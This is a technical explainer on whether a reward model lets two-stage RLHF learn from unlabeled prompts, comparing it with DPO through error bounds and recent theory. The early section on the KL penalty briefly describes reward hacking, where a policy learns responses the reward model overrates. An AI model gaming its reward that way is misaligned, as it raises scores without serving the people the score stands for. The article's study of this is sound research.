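# Does a reward model let two-stage RLHF learn from prompts that no one has labeled?

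## How the two methods use prompts, and where the question came from

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models on people's judgments about which of two answers is better. Developers usually apply it after pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text from a very large corpus, and supervised fine-tuning, in which it learns to imitate answers that people have written. RLHF is appealing largely because people often find it far easier to compare two answers than to write a good one.

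In two-stage RLHF, the usual method, developers first use the human comparisons to train a reward model, a network that gives any answer a numerical score. They then train the language model to write answers that score well. In 2023 a group at Stanford published direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the language model on the comparisons in one step, without a separate reward model. DPO takes less computation and much less engineering. But a reward model can score an answer to any question, including questions for which nobody has compared answers, so two-stage RLHF can keep training the language model on those questions, which standard DPO can't do. How much this ability is worth is disputed.

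### From comparisons to a reward

Let $x$ stand for a *prompt*, the input to a language model, and $y$ for a *response*, its output. The language model under training is the *policy*, written $\pi$. For each prompt, it assigns a probability $\pi(y \mid x)$ to every possible response. Each record in a *preference dataset* $\mathcal{D}$ contains a prompt, two responses, and a label marking the response an annotator preferred. The preferred response is $y_w$ (for "winner") and the other is $y_l$. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) give a typical record in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians. Someone asks who the president of South Africa is. One model answers Jacob Zuma, and another answers Cyril Ramaphosa and adds that the user should check a recent source. The annotator picks the Ramaphosa answer.

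To learn from such records, one needs an assumption about how people choose. Nearly everyone uses the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It supposes that each response has a true reward $r^*(x,y)$, which nobody observes, and that the chance of an annotator preferring $y_1$ to $y_2$ is

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r^*(x,y_1)}}{e^{r^*(x,y_1)} + e^{r^*(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r^*(x,y_1) - r^*(x,y_2)\big),$$

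where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. A reward gap of zero makes the choice a coin flip. A gap of 1 gives the better response a 73% chance of winning, and a gap of 2 gives it 88%. Only gaps matter. Add the same constant to the reward of every response to a prompt and all the probabilities stay as they were, so comparisons can never reveal the absolute level of the reward.

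The reward model $r_\phi$, with network weights $\phi$, is an estimate of $r^*$. Developers fit it by minimizing

$$\mathcal{L}_R(\phi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\big],$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over the records in the dataset. The loss falls as the model gives the preferred responses a larger lead. In practice the reward model is usually a language model whose final layer, the one that predicts text, makes way for a layer that outputs one number. Such a network accepts any prompt and any response as input. It will produce a score for a prompt far outside $\mathcal{D}$ just as readily as for one inside it, though whether that score is any good is an empirical matter.

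### From a reward to a policy

The second stage trains the policy to earn high scores without straying too far from where it started:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{P}}\Big[\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big].$$

Here $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the *reference policy*, normally the model that came out of supervised fine-tuning. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from the reference policy's, and is zero when the two agree. The coefficient $\beta$ sets how strongly the objective penalizes this divergence. The set $\mathcal{P}$ contains the *policy prompts*, the prompts this second stage trains on.

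The penalty exists because the reward model is only an estimate. A policy trained to score well can learn to produce responses that the reward model overrates, which raises its score without making it better by the standard the score is meant to measure. This is called *reward hacking*. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, an OpenAI project on summarizing Reddit posts, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) included the KL term partly to keep the policy's summaries close to the kind the reward model was trained on.

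Most of the work discussed here optimizes this objective with proximal policy optimization (PPO). The policy writes a response to a prompt from $\mathcal{P}$, the reward model scores it, and PPO adjusts the policy's weights to make high-scoring responses more likely, while limiting the size of each update. The cycle then repeats with new responses. This loop needs prompts but no human labels.

The objective also has an exact solution, and DPO depends on it. Take one prompt $x$ and any reward function $r$. Some algebra turns the expression in the large brackets into

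$$\beta \log Z(x) \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi^*(\cdot\mid x)\big), \qquad \pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

The normalizing constant $Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$ makes the probabilities add up to one. It doesn't depend on $\pi$, so the optimal policy is the one that makes the KL term zero, which is $\pi^*$. This is the reference policy with each response reweighted by $e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$. Suppose two responses are equally likely under the reference policy and their rewards differ by 1. If they are the only two responses, the optimal policy gives the higher-reward one a probability of 73% when $\beta = 1$ and 88% when $\beta = 0.5$.

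Real training runs probably stop well short of this optimum. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues used $\beta = 0.02$ for InstructGPT, OpenAI's early instruction-following model, in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). With this value, a reward gap of 1 would multiply the odds between two responses by $e^{50}$ at the optimum, and a finite PPO run seems very unlikely to get anywhere near that. The exact solution is therefore a better guide to what the objective rewards than to what PPO produces.

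### How DPO skips the reward model

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, ran the exact solution backwards. If a reward function determines an optimal policy, then an optimal policy determines its reward function, up to a constant for each prompt:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

The awkward part is $Z(x)$, a sum over every possible response, which is far too expensive to compute for a language model. But the Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, and in that difference $Z(x)$ cancels. What remains contains nothing except policies. Putting it into the reward-model loss in place of $r_\phi$ gives the DPO loss for a policy $\pi_\theta$ with weights $\theta$:

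$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\big[\log \sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_w) - \hat r_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\big].$$

The quantity $\hat r_\theta(x,y) = \beta \log \big(\pi_\theta(y\mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$ is the policy's *implicit reward*. A response has a high implicit reward if training has made it more likely than under the reference policy. Each training step raises the probability of $y_w$ and lowers that of $y_l$, and the step is larger for pairs in which $y_l$ currently has the higher implicit reward.

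Every term in this loss contains a $y_w$ and a $y_l$. An *unlabeled prompt*, one for which nobody has compared responses, has neither, so the loss can't include it. This is easy to miss in Rafailov and colleagues because they write the same $\mathcal{D}$ in the reward-model loss and the policy objective, as if both stages always used the same prompts. That doesn't harm the derivation, but in two-stage RLHF $\mathcal{P}$ can be chosen freely. In *Policy Optimization in RLHF*, Li, Xu and Yu (2023) state explicitly that merging the two stages into one requires the reward and the policy to learn from the same distribution of data.

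Training a DPO policy on labeled prompts also changes its responses to unlabeled ones, often for the better, because the same weights produce all of its responses. The policy even has an implicit reward for every response to every prompt. But standard DPO has no way to train on the unlabeled prompts themselves.

### Three data regimes

Suppose a developer has 1,000 prompts, each with two stored responses and one human label, and another 10,000 prompts with no labels. Li and colleagues distinguish three ways to train a policy in this case. The table assumes that the policy writes eight fresh responses for each prompt it responds to.

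| | Prompts for training the policy | Responses for training the policy | Human labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 1,000 labeled | 2,000 stored | 1,000 |
| Plain two-stage RLHF | the same 1,000 | 8,000 fresh | 1,000 |
| Extended two-stage RLHF | the same 1,000 and 10,000 unlabeled | 88,000 fresh | 1,000 |

The last column is the same in every row, so extended two-stage RLHF collects no more information about what people want than DPO does. If it produces a better policy, it does so by making better use of the same 1,000 judgments.

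Switching from DPO to plain two-stage RLHF adds new *responses*. Stored responses often come from a model other than the one being trained. In the summarization experiments of Rafailov and colleagues, for instance, people had labeled summaries from a different fine-tuned model. As a policy changes, it also starts to make mistakes that no stored response contains. A reward model can score those mistakes as they appear, but the DPO loss can't because it uses only fixed pairs.

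Extended two-stage RLHF adds new prompts to those used in plain two-stage RLHF. If the labeled prompts are mostly about cooking and travel, and the unlabeled ones include tax questions, the extended method also trains the policy on tax questions. The gain from new prompts is separate from the gain from fresh responses, and either could be large while the other is zero.

People often confuse new prompts with fresh responses to old prompts. Li and colleagues use one phrase, "out-of-preference data", for both. More often, people compare PPO with DPO, find PPO ahead, and credit the reward model's ability to handle unlabeled prompts. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (Ivison, Wang and colleagues, 2024) treats the prompts used to train the policy as a separate factor from the preference data, the reward model and the learning algorithm. It compares PPO with DPO on five preference datasets, using the same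 prompts for both methods, and PPO scores 0.7 points higher on average across the benchmarks. Because PPO had no new prompts, they can't explain its lead, but fresh responses, the separate reward model or PPO itself may.

In the table, extended two-stage RLHF trains on eleven times as many fresh responses as the plain version, so comparing the two directly would not separate the effect of new prompts from the effect of a longer run. A cleaner test would hold the reward model, the algorithm and the number of responses fixed and change only the prompts. For example, the policy could generate 8,000 responses by answering each labeled prompt eight times, or by answering 8,000 different prompts from the full pool once each.

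### What the argument assumes

The case for extended two-stage RLHF rests on three premises:

1. Unlabeled prompts are cheap.
2. The reward model is accurate enough on them.
3. Training on them improves the policy where training on the labeled prompts alone would not.

The claim that unlabeled prompts are cheap is the easiest to accept. Anyone who runs a chatbot accumulates prompts, and Li and colleagues point to lmsys-chat-1m, a public collection of a million prompts from real users with no preference labels. Labeling requires paid human work. Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors, screened them and wrote them detailed instructions. Using an unlabeled prompt still requires computation, since the policy has to write responses and the reward model has to score them. There may also be few real prompts to collect for narrow or brand-new uses.

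Accuracy is harder to judge, partly because no fixed level counts as "enough." The reward models that Ouyang and colleagues tested predicted the choices of the labelers who had supplied their training data 72.4% of the time, about as often as those labelers agreed with each other (72.6%). For labelers whose judgments were not used in training, accuracy was 69.6%. That last figure measures how well the models generalize to new people, but the premise is about new prompts. All of these accuracy figures also describe the reward model before any policy has optimized against it. A reward model can rank ordinary responses well and still overrate the unusual ones that a policy finds after thousands of updates. An unlabeled prompt has no human comparisons to constrain the scores, so more training on it could just increase reward hacking. The KL penalty limits the damage but doesn't make the scores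 more accurate.

The premise about improvement gets the least attention and is probably the crux. Even if the reward model is accurate on the 10,000 unlabeled prompts, it learned whatever it knows about them from the 1,000 labeled ones. The policy can learn from those 1,000 as well, and the two networks tend to be similar. Stiennon and colleagues, for example, started both from the same kind of fine-tuned summarizer. If the policy generalizes from the labels to new prompts as well as the reward model does, then training it on new prompts will add little. The premise therefore depends on some difference between the two. Judging a response might be easier to learn than writing one, or a policy might need many examples to turn a preference it has in some sense learned into consistent behavior. Liu and colleagues reach a similar conclusion in their advice on choosing between the methods. They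 favor explicit reward modeling when labels are scarce or when the statistical model may be wrong, and DPO when the policy can represent the underlying preferences well.

### Where the question came from

RLHF began using unlabeled prompts because it was convenient. For supervised fine-tuning, Stiennon and colleagues needed Reddit posts with human-written summaries of suitable length and quality, and they had 123,169. PPO needs no reference summaries, so for that stage they brought back posts whose summaries they had thrown out. This gave them 287,790 posts, of which they held out about 5%. They reported 64,832 human comparisons, so most of the posts in the PPO stage would have had no label even if every comparison had concerned a different post. They ran PPO for a million episodes, each consisting of one response to one post, or three to four summaries per post.

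Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024) later kept this split when they openly rebuilt the summarization pipeline in *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*. They trained the reward model on 92,858 comparisons and took the PPO prompts from a different file, which contained the 116,722 posts for supervised fine-tuning. Both files come from the same Reddit collection, so some posts may well be in both.

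InstructGPT is the early example outside summarization. Ouyang and colleagues trained its reward model on 33,207 prompts, 26,584 from customers of OpenAI's API and 6,623 from labelers. For each prompt, a labeler ranked four to nine responses, which yielded 6 to 36 pairwise comparisons. The PPO stage used another set of 31,144 prompts, all from customers and "without any human labels". It ran for 256,000 episodes, so the policy generated about eight responses to each prompt.

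These counts don't quite fit the usual picture of a small labeled set and a much larger unlabeled one. Li and colleagues cite InstructGPT when they write that the unlabeled set is usually at least as large as the labeled one, but InstructGPT's unlabeled set was about 6% smaller. Its PPO stage also replaced the labeled prompts with unlabeled ones, whereas the extended regime in the table adds unlabeled prompts to the labeled ones. The two sets had a similar mix of tasks, so the reward model never had to score anything very unfamiliar, but the labeled prompts may already have covered most of what the policy needed. The InstructGPT paper's main comparisons are with GPT-3 and supervised models, so they can't show how much the unlabeled prompts contributed.

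Researchers had little reason to ask this question while everyone used two stages. It arose with DPO, which cannot train on unlabeled prompts. Rafailov and colleagues noted that their PPO baseline had trained on extra unlabeled Reddit prompts that DPO could not use, yet the DPO policy did better when they tested both on news articles. They took this as early evidence that DPO policies generalize about as well as PPO policies. They left open whether DPO could "similarly make effective use of unlabeled prompts" by having its own policy label them. The word "similarly" implies that PPO had made effective use of such prompts, but their comparison couldn't establish that because the algorithm, the responses and the prompts all differed.

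## Theory for the advantage: splitting the error into reward, prompt and response parts

Comparisons of PPO with DPO often mix together the effects of prompts and responses. Li and colleagues separate them in a short proposition that bounds how far a learned policy falls short of the best possible one. This proposition is probably the most direct theoretical argument for training on unlabeled prompts.

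### Three sources of error

Suppose users send prompts from some distribution $\rho$. The value of a policy is the average true reward it earns on those prompts:

$$V(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\rho}\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r^*(x,y)\big].$$

Let $\pi_{\text{best}}$ be the policy with the highest value and $\hat\pi$ the policy that training produces. The *optimality gap* is $V(\pi_{\text{best}}) - V(\hat\pi)$. All rewards here lie between 0 and 1, so the gap does too.

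Nobody can maximize $V$ directly, because nobody observes $r^*$ or has every prompt that users will send. Training instead maximizes a substitute, and Li and colleagues sort the resulting errors into three kinds. In the definitions below, $\sup$ (the supremum) is in effect the largest value, and a hat on an expectation means an average over a finite sample.

- The *reward error* is the reward model's largest mistake on any response to any prompt: $\varepsilon_{\text{rew}} = \sup_{x,y} |r_\phi(x,y) - r^*(x,y)|$.
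- The *prompt-sampling error* comes from training on $m$ prompts instead of the whole distribution. It is the most that any policy's average reward on those $m$ prompts can differ from its average over $\rho$, under any reward function $r$ with values in $[0,1]$: $\varepsilon_{\text{prompt}} = \sup_{\pi,r} \big|\mathbb{E}_x\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(x,y)] - \hat{\mathbb{E}}_x\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(x,y)]\big|$.
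- The *response-sampling error* comes from judging a policy by a few stored responses instead of everything it might write: $\varepsilon_{\text{resp}} = \sup_{\pi,r,x} \big|\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(x,y)] - \hat{\mathbb{E}}_{y}[r(x,y)]\big|$.

### Deriving the bounds

Take two-stage RLHF without a KL penalty ($\beta = 0$), so that the policy simply maximizes its average reward-model score on the policy prompts. Write $V_\phi$ for the value with $r_\phi$ in place of $r^*$, and $\hat V_\phi$ for the same quantity averaged over the $m$ policy prompts only. The optimality gap is then a sum of five differences, in which everything except the two ends cancels:

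$$\begin{aligned}
V(\pi_{\text{best}}) - V(\hat\pi) =\;& \big[V(\pi_{\text{best}}) - V_\phi(\pi_{\text{best}})\big] && \le \varepsilon_{\text{rew}}\\
&+ \big[V_\phi(\pi_{\text{best}}) - \hat V_\phi(\pi_{\text{best}})\big] && \le \varepsilon_{\text{prompt}}\\
&+ \big[\hat V_\phi(\pi_{\text{best}}) - \hat V_\phi(\hat\pi)\big] && \le 0\\
&+ \big[\hat V_\phi(\hat\pi) - V_\phi(\hat\pi)\big] && \le \varepsilon_{\text{prompt}}\\
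&+ \big[V_\phi(\hat\pi) - V(\hat\pi)\big] && \le \varepsilon_{\text{rew}}.
\end{aligned}$$

The middle line can't be positive because $\hat\pi$ has the highest $\hat V_\phi$ of any policy. Adding up the lines gives

$$V(\pi_{\text{best}}) - V(\hat\pi) \;\le\; 2\varepsilon_{\text{rew}} + 2\varepsilon_{\text{prompt}}.$$

Each error counts twice because it can make the best policy look worse than it is and the learned policy look better than it is.

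For direct methods, Li and colleagues assume that the policy maximizes an estimate of $\hat V_\phi$ built from the stored responses. The middle line can then be positive, since the policy with the highest estimate need not have the highest $\hat V_\phi$. Swapping the estimate in for $\hat V_\phi$ costs at most $\varepsilon_{\text{resp}}$ for each of the two policies, so the bound grows to

$$V(\pi_{\text{best}}) - V(\hat\pi) \;\le\; 2\varepsilon_{\text{rew}} + 2\varepsilon_{\text{prompt}} + 2\varepsilon_{\text{resp}}.$$

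A two-stage method can sample as many new responses to a prompt as its computing budget allows, so Li and colleagues treat the average over responses as exact, which removes the $2\varepsilon_{\text{resp}}$ term. Unlabeled prompts increase $m$, which shrinks $2\varepsilon_{\text{prompt}}$. Li and colleagues don't write out a separate bound for the case with unlabeled prompts because the proof would be almost the same. Neither change affects $\varepsilon_{\text{rew}}$, which depends on the human labels.

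### A worked example

Putting numbers on this requires a formula for the prompt-sampling error. Suppose the developer chooses from a finite class $\Pi$ of policies and a finite class $\mathcal{R}$ of reward functions. For any one policy and reward function, the average over $m$ independent prompts from $\rho$ is an average of $m$ numbers between 0 and 1. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about such averages, puts the chance of missing the true mean by more than $t$ at no more than $2e^{-2mt^2}$. Adding up this chance over every pair of policy and reward function, and setting the total equal to a failure probability $\delta$, gives

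$$\varepsilon_{\text{prompt}} \le \sqrt{\frac{L}{2m}}, \qquad L = \log\frac{2\,|\Pi|\,|\mathcal{R}|}{\delta},$$

with probability at least $1-\delta$. With 5,000 policies, 5,000 reward functions and $\delta = 0.1$, $L$ is about 20. Suppose the reward error is 0.15.

| Policy prompts | Bound on prompt-sampling error | Bound on optimality gap |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.100 | 0.50 |
| 10,000 | 0.032 | 0.36 |
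| 100,000 | 0.010 | 0.32 |
| unlimited | 0 | 0.30 |

Going from 1,000 prompts to 10,000 lowers the bound by 0.14, and going from 10,000 to 100,000 lowers it by only another 0.04. The bound cannot fall below 0.30, which is twice the reward error, however many prompts are used.

In the worst case, the error does not fall below that floor. Suppose every prompt has one response with a true reward of 0.65 and another with 0.35. If the reward model underrates the better response by 0.15 and overrates the worse one by 0.15, it scores both at 0.50. A policy that chooses the worse response loses 0.30 in true reward, and training on more prompts would not reduce that loss.

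More labels can lower the bound by reducing the reward error. Halving that error to 0.075 with the original 1,000 prompts gives a bound of 0.35, slightly better than keeping the original error and using ten times as many prompts. If the reward error shrinks with the square root of the number of labels, halving it takes four times as many labels. For a developer who started with 1,000 labels, 3,000 more labels would then lower the bound about as much as 9,000 unlabeled prompts. The prompts are surely cheaper, so it makes sense to add them first. After that, most of the remaining bound is reward error, which more prompts can't reduce.

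### Problems with the bounds

Both results are upper bounds, so they don't prove that two-stage RLHF is better. The direct method has a larger bound, but its actual gap could still be smaller. Proving a separation would take a lower bound showing that the direct method must do worse on some problem. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) restates a theorem by Song and colleagues that proves this kind of separation for responses. To be sure of reaching the best policy, offline methods such as DPO need stored responses that cover whatever any policy might produce, while online reinforcement learning needs coverage only of what the best policy would produce. The theorem doesn't concern the number of prompts.

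The general definition of the prompt-sampling error is also too pessimistic to be useful. It allows a reward function that equals 0 on the $m$ training prompts and 1 on all others. If prompts are continuous, as in some toy problems, the training prompts have zero probability in total. The average reward is therefore 0 on the sample and 1 on the distribution, so $\varepsilon_{\text{prompt}}$ equals 1 however large $m$ is. The bound is then at least 2, although the gap it bounds can't exceed 1. Real prompts are discrete, but long ones rarely recur word for word, so the problem is nearly as bad. The worked example avoids it by allowing only a finite list of policies and reward functions. This restriction is valid because the proof needs only the reward model that training produced and the policies it could have chosen. However, extra prompts then help in theory only if the policies and rewards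 are simple enough. Li and colleagues call their analysis "quite basic" because it measures every error by its worst case.

The reward error has a similar problem. Adding a constant to every reward for a prompt increases $\varepsilon_{\text{rew}}$ but doesn't change which policy is best, so one must remove any such constant before measuring the error. The definition also takes the worst case over all prompts, labeled or not, so assuming that $\varepsilon_{\text{rew}}$ is small means assuming that the reward model is accurate enough on unlabeled prompts, which is disputed. Li and colleagues write that the reward error vanishes as the preference data grow without limit. That requires labels that cover all the relevant kinds of prompts and responses, and a reward model that can represent the true reward.

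A more serious problem is that the bound for direct methods doesn't cover DPO. Li and colleagues analyze a stand-in objective, which adds up the reward-model scores of the stored responses and subtracts a KL penalty. The policy appears only in the penalty, so at $\beta = 0$, the case in the proposition, every policy does equally well. The DPO loss doesn't distinguish between policies there either, because every implicit reward is zero and the loss is always $\log 2$. The DPO derivation starts from the exact solution of the full objective, which averages over all responses, although Li and colleagues credit Rafailov and colleagues with showing that the stand-in and the reward-model loss merge into DPO. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) proves that the two methods can even have different optima, because when a condition linking them fails, some policy has a lower DPO loss than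 the policy that is optimal for RLHF.

The same five-line argument does give a bound for DPO if $\beta$ is positive and the value includes the KL penalty. By the exact solution, any policy is optimal for its own implicit reward on every prompt. Replacing $r_\phi$ with the implicit reward therefore makes the prompt and response terms zero, so DPO's gap is at most twice the error of its implicit reward. This is an inference from the algebra, and Li and colleagues don't state it. The bound doesn't make DPO the better method, since its implicit reward may be badly wrong on prompts and responses missing from the preference dataset. The bound for two-stage RLHF includes the error of its explicit reward model plus a prompt-sampling error, while DPO's includes only the error of its implicit reward. On these bounds, two-stage RLHF comes out ahead only if its reward model is more accurate than DPO's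 implicit reward by enough to make up for the prompt-sampling error.

### Rates for linear rewards

Nika, Mandal and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization*, analyze the DPO loss itself and include the KL penalty. In exchange, they make strong assumptions about the form of the reward and the policy. The reward is a weighted sum of $d_R$ known features of the prompt and response. The policy is *log-linear*, meaning that its log-probabilities are a weighted sum of $d_P$ features, up to normalization. With $n$ labeled comparisons and exact optimization, and leaving out constants and logarithms, the optimality gaps are

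$$\text{two-stage RLHF:}\;\; \beta D + \sqrt{\frac{d_R}{n}}, \qquad\qquad \text{DPO:}\;\; \beta D + \frac{d_P}{\beta n}.$$

Here $D$ is the KL divergence of the best policy from the reference policy. The term $\beta D$ accounts for the reward lost to the KL penalty, since the gap counts only true reward. Two-stage RLHF can make this term small by lowering $\beta$. DPO can't lower $\beta$ very far because its other term grows as $\beta$ shrinks. The best $\beta$ for DPO is proportional to $\sqrt{d_P/n}$, which turns the other term into $\sqrt{d_P/n}$.

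The comparison then depends on whether the reward is simpler than the policy. If the policy needs four times as many features as the reward, DPO needs about four times as many labels to reach the same error. DPO does better when no linear function fits the true reward. Two-stage RLHF then has an extra error that more labels can't reduce, while DPO can shrink its extra error by tuning $\beta$, as long as a log-linear policy is still close to optimal. Nika and colleagues also prove lower bounds that match these rates on worst-case problems, which makes their comparison stronger evidence than one between two upper bounds.

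None of this measures the gain from unlabeled prompts. In the RLHF policy stage of Nika and colleagues, the prompts come from the preference dataset, so $n$ is the number of both labels and policy prompts. A lemma in their appendix isolates the error from sampling prompts, which is of order $1/\sqrt{n}$, and they then absorb it into the larger term $\sqrt{d_R/n}$. With $m$ unlabeled prompts, the prompt error would become $1/\sqrt{m}$, but the overall rate would stay the same. Liu and colleagues list 4,096 features for LLaMA 7B, a mid-sized language model. With that many reward features and a failure probability of 5%, the reward term is about 29 times the prompt term, ignoring other constants.

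The lemma probably understates the prompt term. It relies on Hoeffding's inequality, which applies to a policy fixed in advance, but training chooses the policy using the same prompts. Accounting for this would probably add an error of order $\sqrt{d_P/m}$, unless the prompts are varied enough to determine the policy exactly. Unlabeled prompts would then matter most when the policy is much more complex than the reward, which is also when two-stage RLHF has its advantage over DPO.

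The proofs also assume that the two stages use independent data. Nika and colleagues note that the standard way to ensure this is to split the dataset into two batches. But the policy stage needs only prompts, so unlabeled prompts from the same distribution could serve as the second batch, leaving every label for the reward model. This is an inference from their proof, and they don't discuss it. Using unlabeled prompts this way would give the reward model twice as many labels as an even split and cut the reward term by about 29%. InstructGPT's separate PPO prompts were in effect such a batch.

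Independence also tightens the bound in the worked example. If the developer chooses a reward model before drawing the policy prompts, Hoeffding's inequality only has to cover the 5,000 policies, rather than every pair. $L$ falls from 20 to about 11.5, and the bound at 1,000 prompts falls from 0.50 to 0.45. Both gains are modest, and neither improves the rate at which the error shrinks.

### Bounds that count labels and prompts separately

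As of late 2026, no published bound on the optimality gap of two-stage RLHF appears to have separate counts for human comparisons and unlabeled prompts. Many analyses leave out the prompt count. Liu and colleagues, for example, write the policy stage as an average over the entire prompt distribution, which in effect assumes an unlimited supply of prompts.

The nearest recent result is by Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*. They bound the difference between the objective a developer measures during training and the policy's true regularized value, which is related to the optimality gap but isn't the same thing. For a fixed policy, $m$ prompts and $K$ responses per prompt, the sampling part of their bound is

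$$(1 + 2\beta\tau)\left(\sqrt{\frac{\log(4/\delta)}{2m}} + \sqrt{\frac{\log(4/\delta)}{2mK}}\right).$$

Hoeffding's inequality requires bounded variables, but the log-ratios in the KL penalty are unbounded. The analysis therefore clips them at $\pm\tau$, which adds a separate bias term. Li and colleagues avoid this problem by setting $\beta = 0$.

More responses to the same prompts shrink only the term that contains $K$. If every response takes the same amount of computation, the bound is lowest with one response per prompt. With 8,000 responses in total, using 8,000 prompts once each makes the sampling part about 48% smaller than using 1,000 prompts eight times each. The best number of responses per prompt rises when reading each new prompt takes a lot of computation. If it takes eight times as much as writing a response, the formula of Tang and colleagues gives four responses per prompt.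 These results support using more prompts even when the total number of responses is fixed, although the formula assumes the widest possible spread of rewards. If rewards vary much more between responses to the same prompt than between prompts, a refined version of the rule gives more responses per prompt.

Labels affect Tang and colleagues' bound only through the reward model's average error on the kind of data it was trained on. The bound multiplies this error by one factor for how far the policy's responses have drifted and another for how much users' prompts differ from the labeled ones. Suppose tax questions make up 1% of the labeled prompts and half of what users ask, with the mix inside each topic unchanged. The prompt factor is then about 5. If the labeled distribution contains no tax questions, the factor is infinite and the bound is useless. Extra unlabeled tax questions wouldn't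 reduce the factor in either case. Tang and colleagues state that they derive no rule for how many labels to collect.

Older work on sequential decision problems counts labeled and unlabeled data separately. Hu, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *The Provable Benefits of Unsupervised Data Sharing for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, study $N_0$ records with numerical rewards and $N_1$ records without. Ignoring constants and differences in data quality, one part of their bound shrinks like $1/\sqrt{N_0 + N_1}$ and the other like $1/\sqrt{N_0}$. The unlabeled records help because they show how actions change the state of the environment. This benefit doesn't carry over to training on separate prompts, which has no such dynamics to learn. In both settings, unlabeled data can't reduce uncertainty about the reward. *Provable Reward-Agnostic Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) is consistent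 with this. Its method collects unlabeled experience and human comparisons in separate steps, and the number of comparisons it needs depends on the complexity of the reward and not on the dynamics.

The method in *Semi-Supervised Preference Optimization with Limited Feedback* (Lee, Lim and colleagues, 2025) is closer to DPO and trains on a few labeled pairs and many unpaired responses. The paper's main theorem concerns a score threshold that separates preferred from rejected responses. The theorem involves only the number of labeled pairs, and it doesn't bound the quality of the resulting policy.

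Li, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF*, study only the error from sampling prompts. They assume that the developer knows the true reward of every response, that this reward is linear in known features, and that the policy has the matching form. The gap then shrinks at least as fast as about $1/\sqrt{m}$, even when the prompts don't cover every feature. They also prove that if the prompt distribution covers every feature, then past a finite number of prompts, roughly proportional to the number of features, the policy that is optimal on the sample is very likely to be exactly the true optimum. This is because a single setting of the weights is best for every prompt, so a varied enough sample determines it completely. The prompt-sampling error is then zero, so more prompts don't improve the policy.

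## Theory against the advantage: when extra prompts can add nothing

In the result just described, more prompts stop helping once the sample determines the best policy. Under other assumptions, unlabeled prompts never help, because DPO trained on the labeled prompts alone returns the same policy that two-stage RLHF would reach with any number of extra prompts.

### Scores computed from the same labels

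When a reward model scores a response to a new prompt, the score can look like a new human judgment. It is really a calculation from weights that the developer fitted to the old labels. The *data-processing inequality*, a basic result in information theory, implies that no such calculation can add evidence about what people want. Write $I(a;b)$ for the mutual information between two quantities, which measures how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. The labels $\mathcal{D}$ depend on the true reward, the reward model depends on the labels, and the trained policy $\hat\pi$ depends on the reward model, so

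$$I(r^*;\hat\pi) \;\le\; I(r^*; r_\phi) \;\le\; I(r^*;\mathcal{D}).$$

Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, use this inequality to ask why training against a learned reward should ever beat fitting the policy directly. Their argument is about fresh responses, but it applies equally to unlabeled prompts.

Unlabeled prompts can still help without violating the inequality. They carry information about what users ask, and a policy's value depends on that as well as on the true reward. The inequality also limits only how much information is available, and DPO may not use all of it. Swamy and colleagues give the example of a Sudoku, which gets easier as someone fills in squares even though the original clues already determine the solution. Finally, if a developer builds the reward model from a larger pretrained model than the policy, or adds other people's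 comparisons, the reward model contains information that the policy never had, and unlabeled prompts are one way to pass it on.

### When both methods return the same policy

Swamy and colleagues turn the objection into two theorems. Theorem 2.2 leaves out the reference policy and rewards entropy instead, which measures how widely a policy spreads its probability over responses. It assumes that the reward models a developer can fit are exactly the log-probabilities of the policies the developer can train. It also assumes exact optimization, with a single best solution at each step. The proof is short:

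1. Fitting a reward model and fitting a policy directly now minimize the same loss over the same set of functions. The results must match, so $\hat r(x,y) = \log \hat\pi(y\mid x)$ for every prompt and response.
2. The second stage looks for the policy $\pi$ with the highest expected reward plus entropy. On each prompt, that sum equals $-D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\hat\pi)$.
3. This is largest, at zero, when $\pi = \hat\pi$. The second stage returns the policy that direct fitting had already found.

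Theorem 2.3 restores the reference policy, with $\beta = 1$, and shows that two-stage RLHF and DPO return the same policy. It also assumes that the policies the developer can train include those that minimize the relevant losses over all possible policies.

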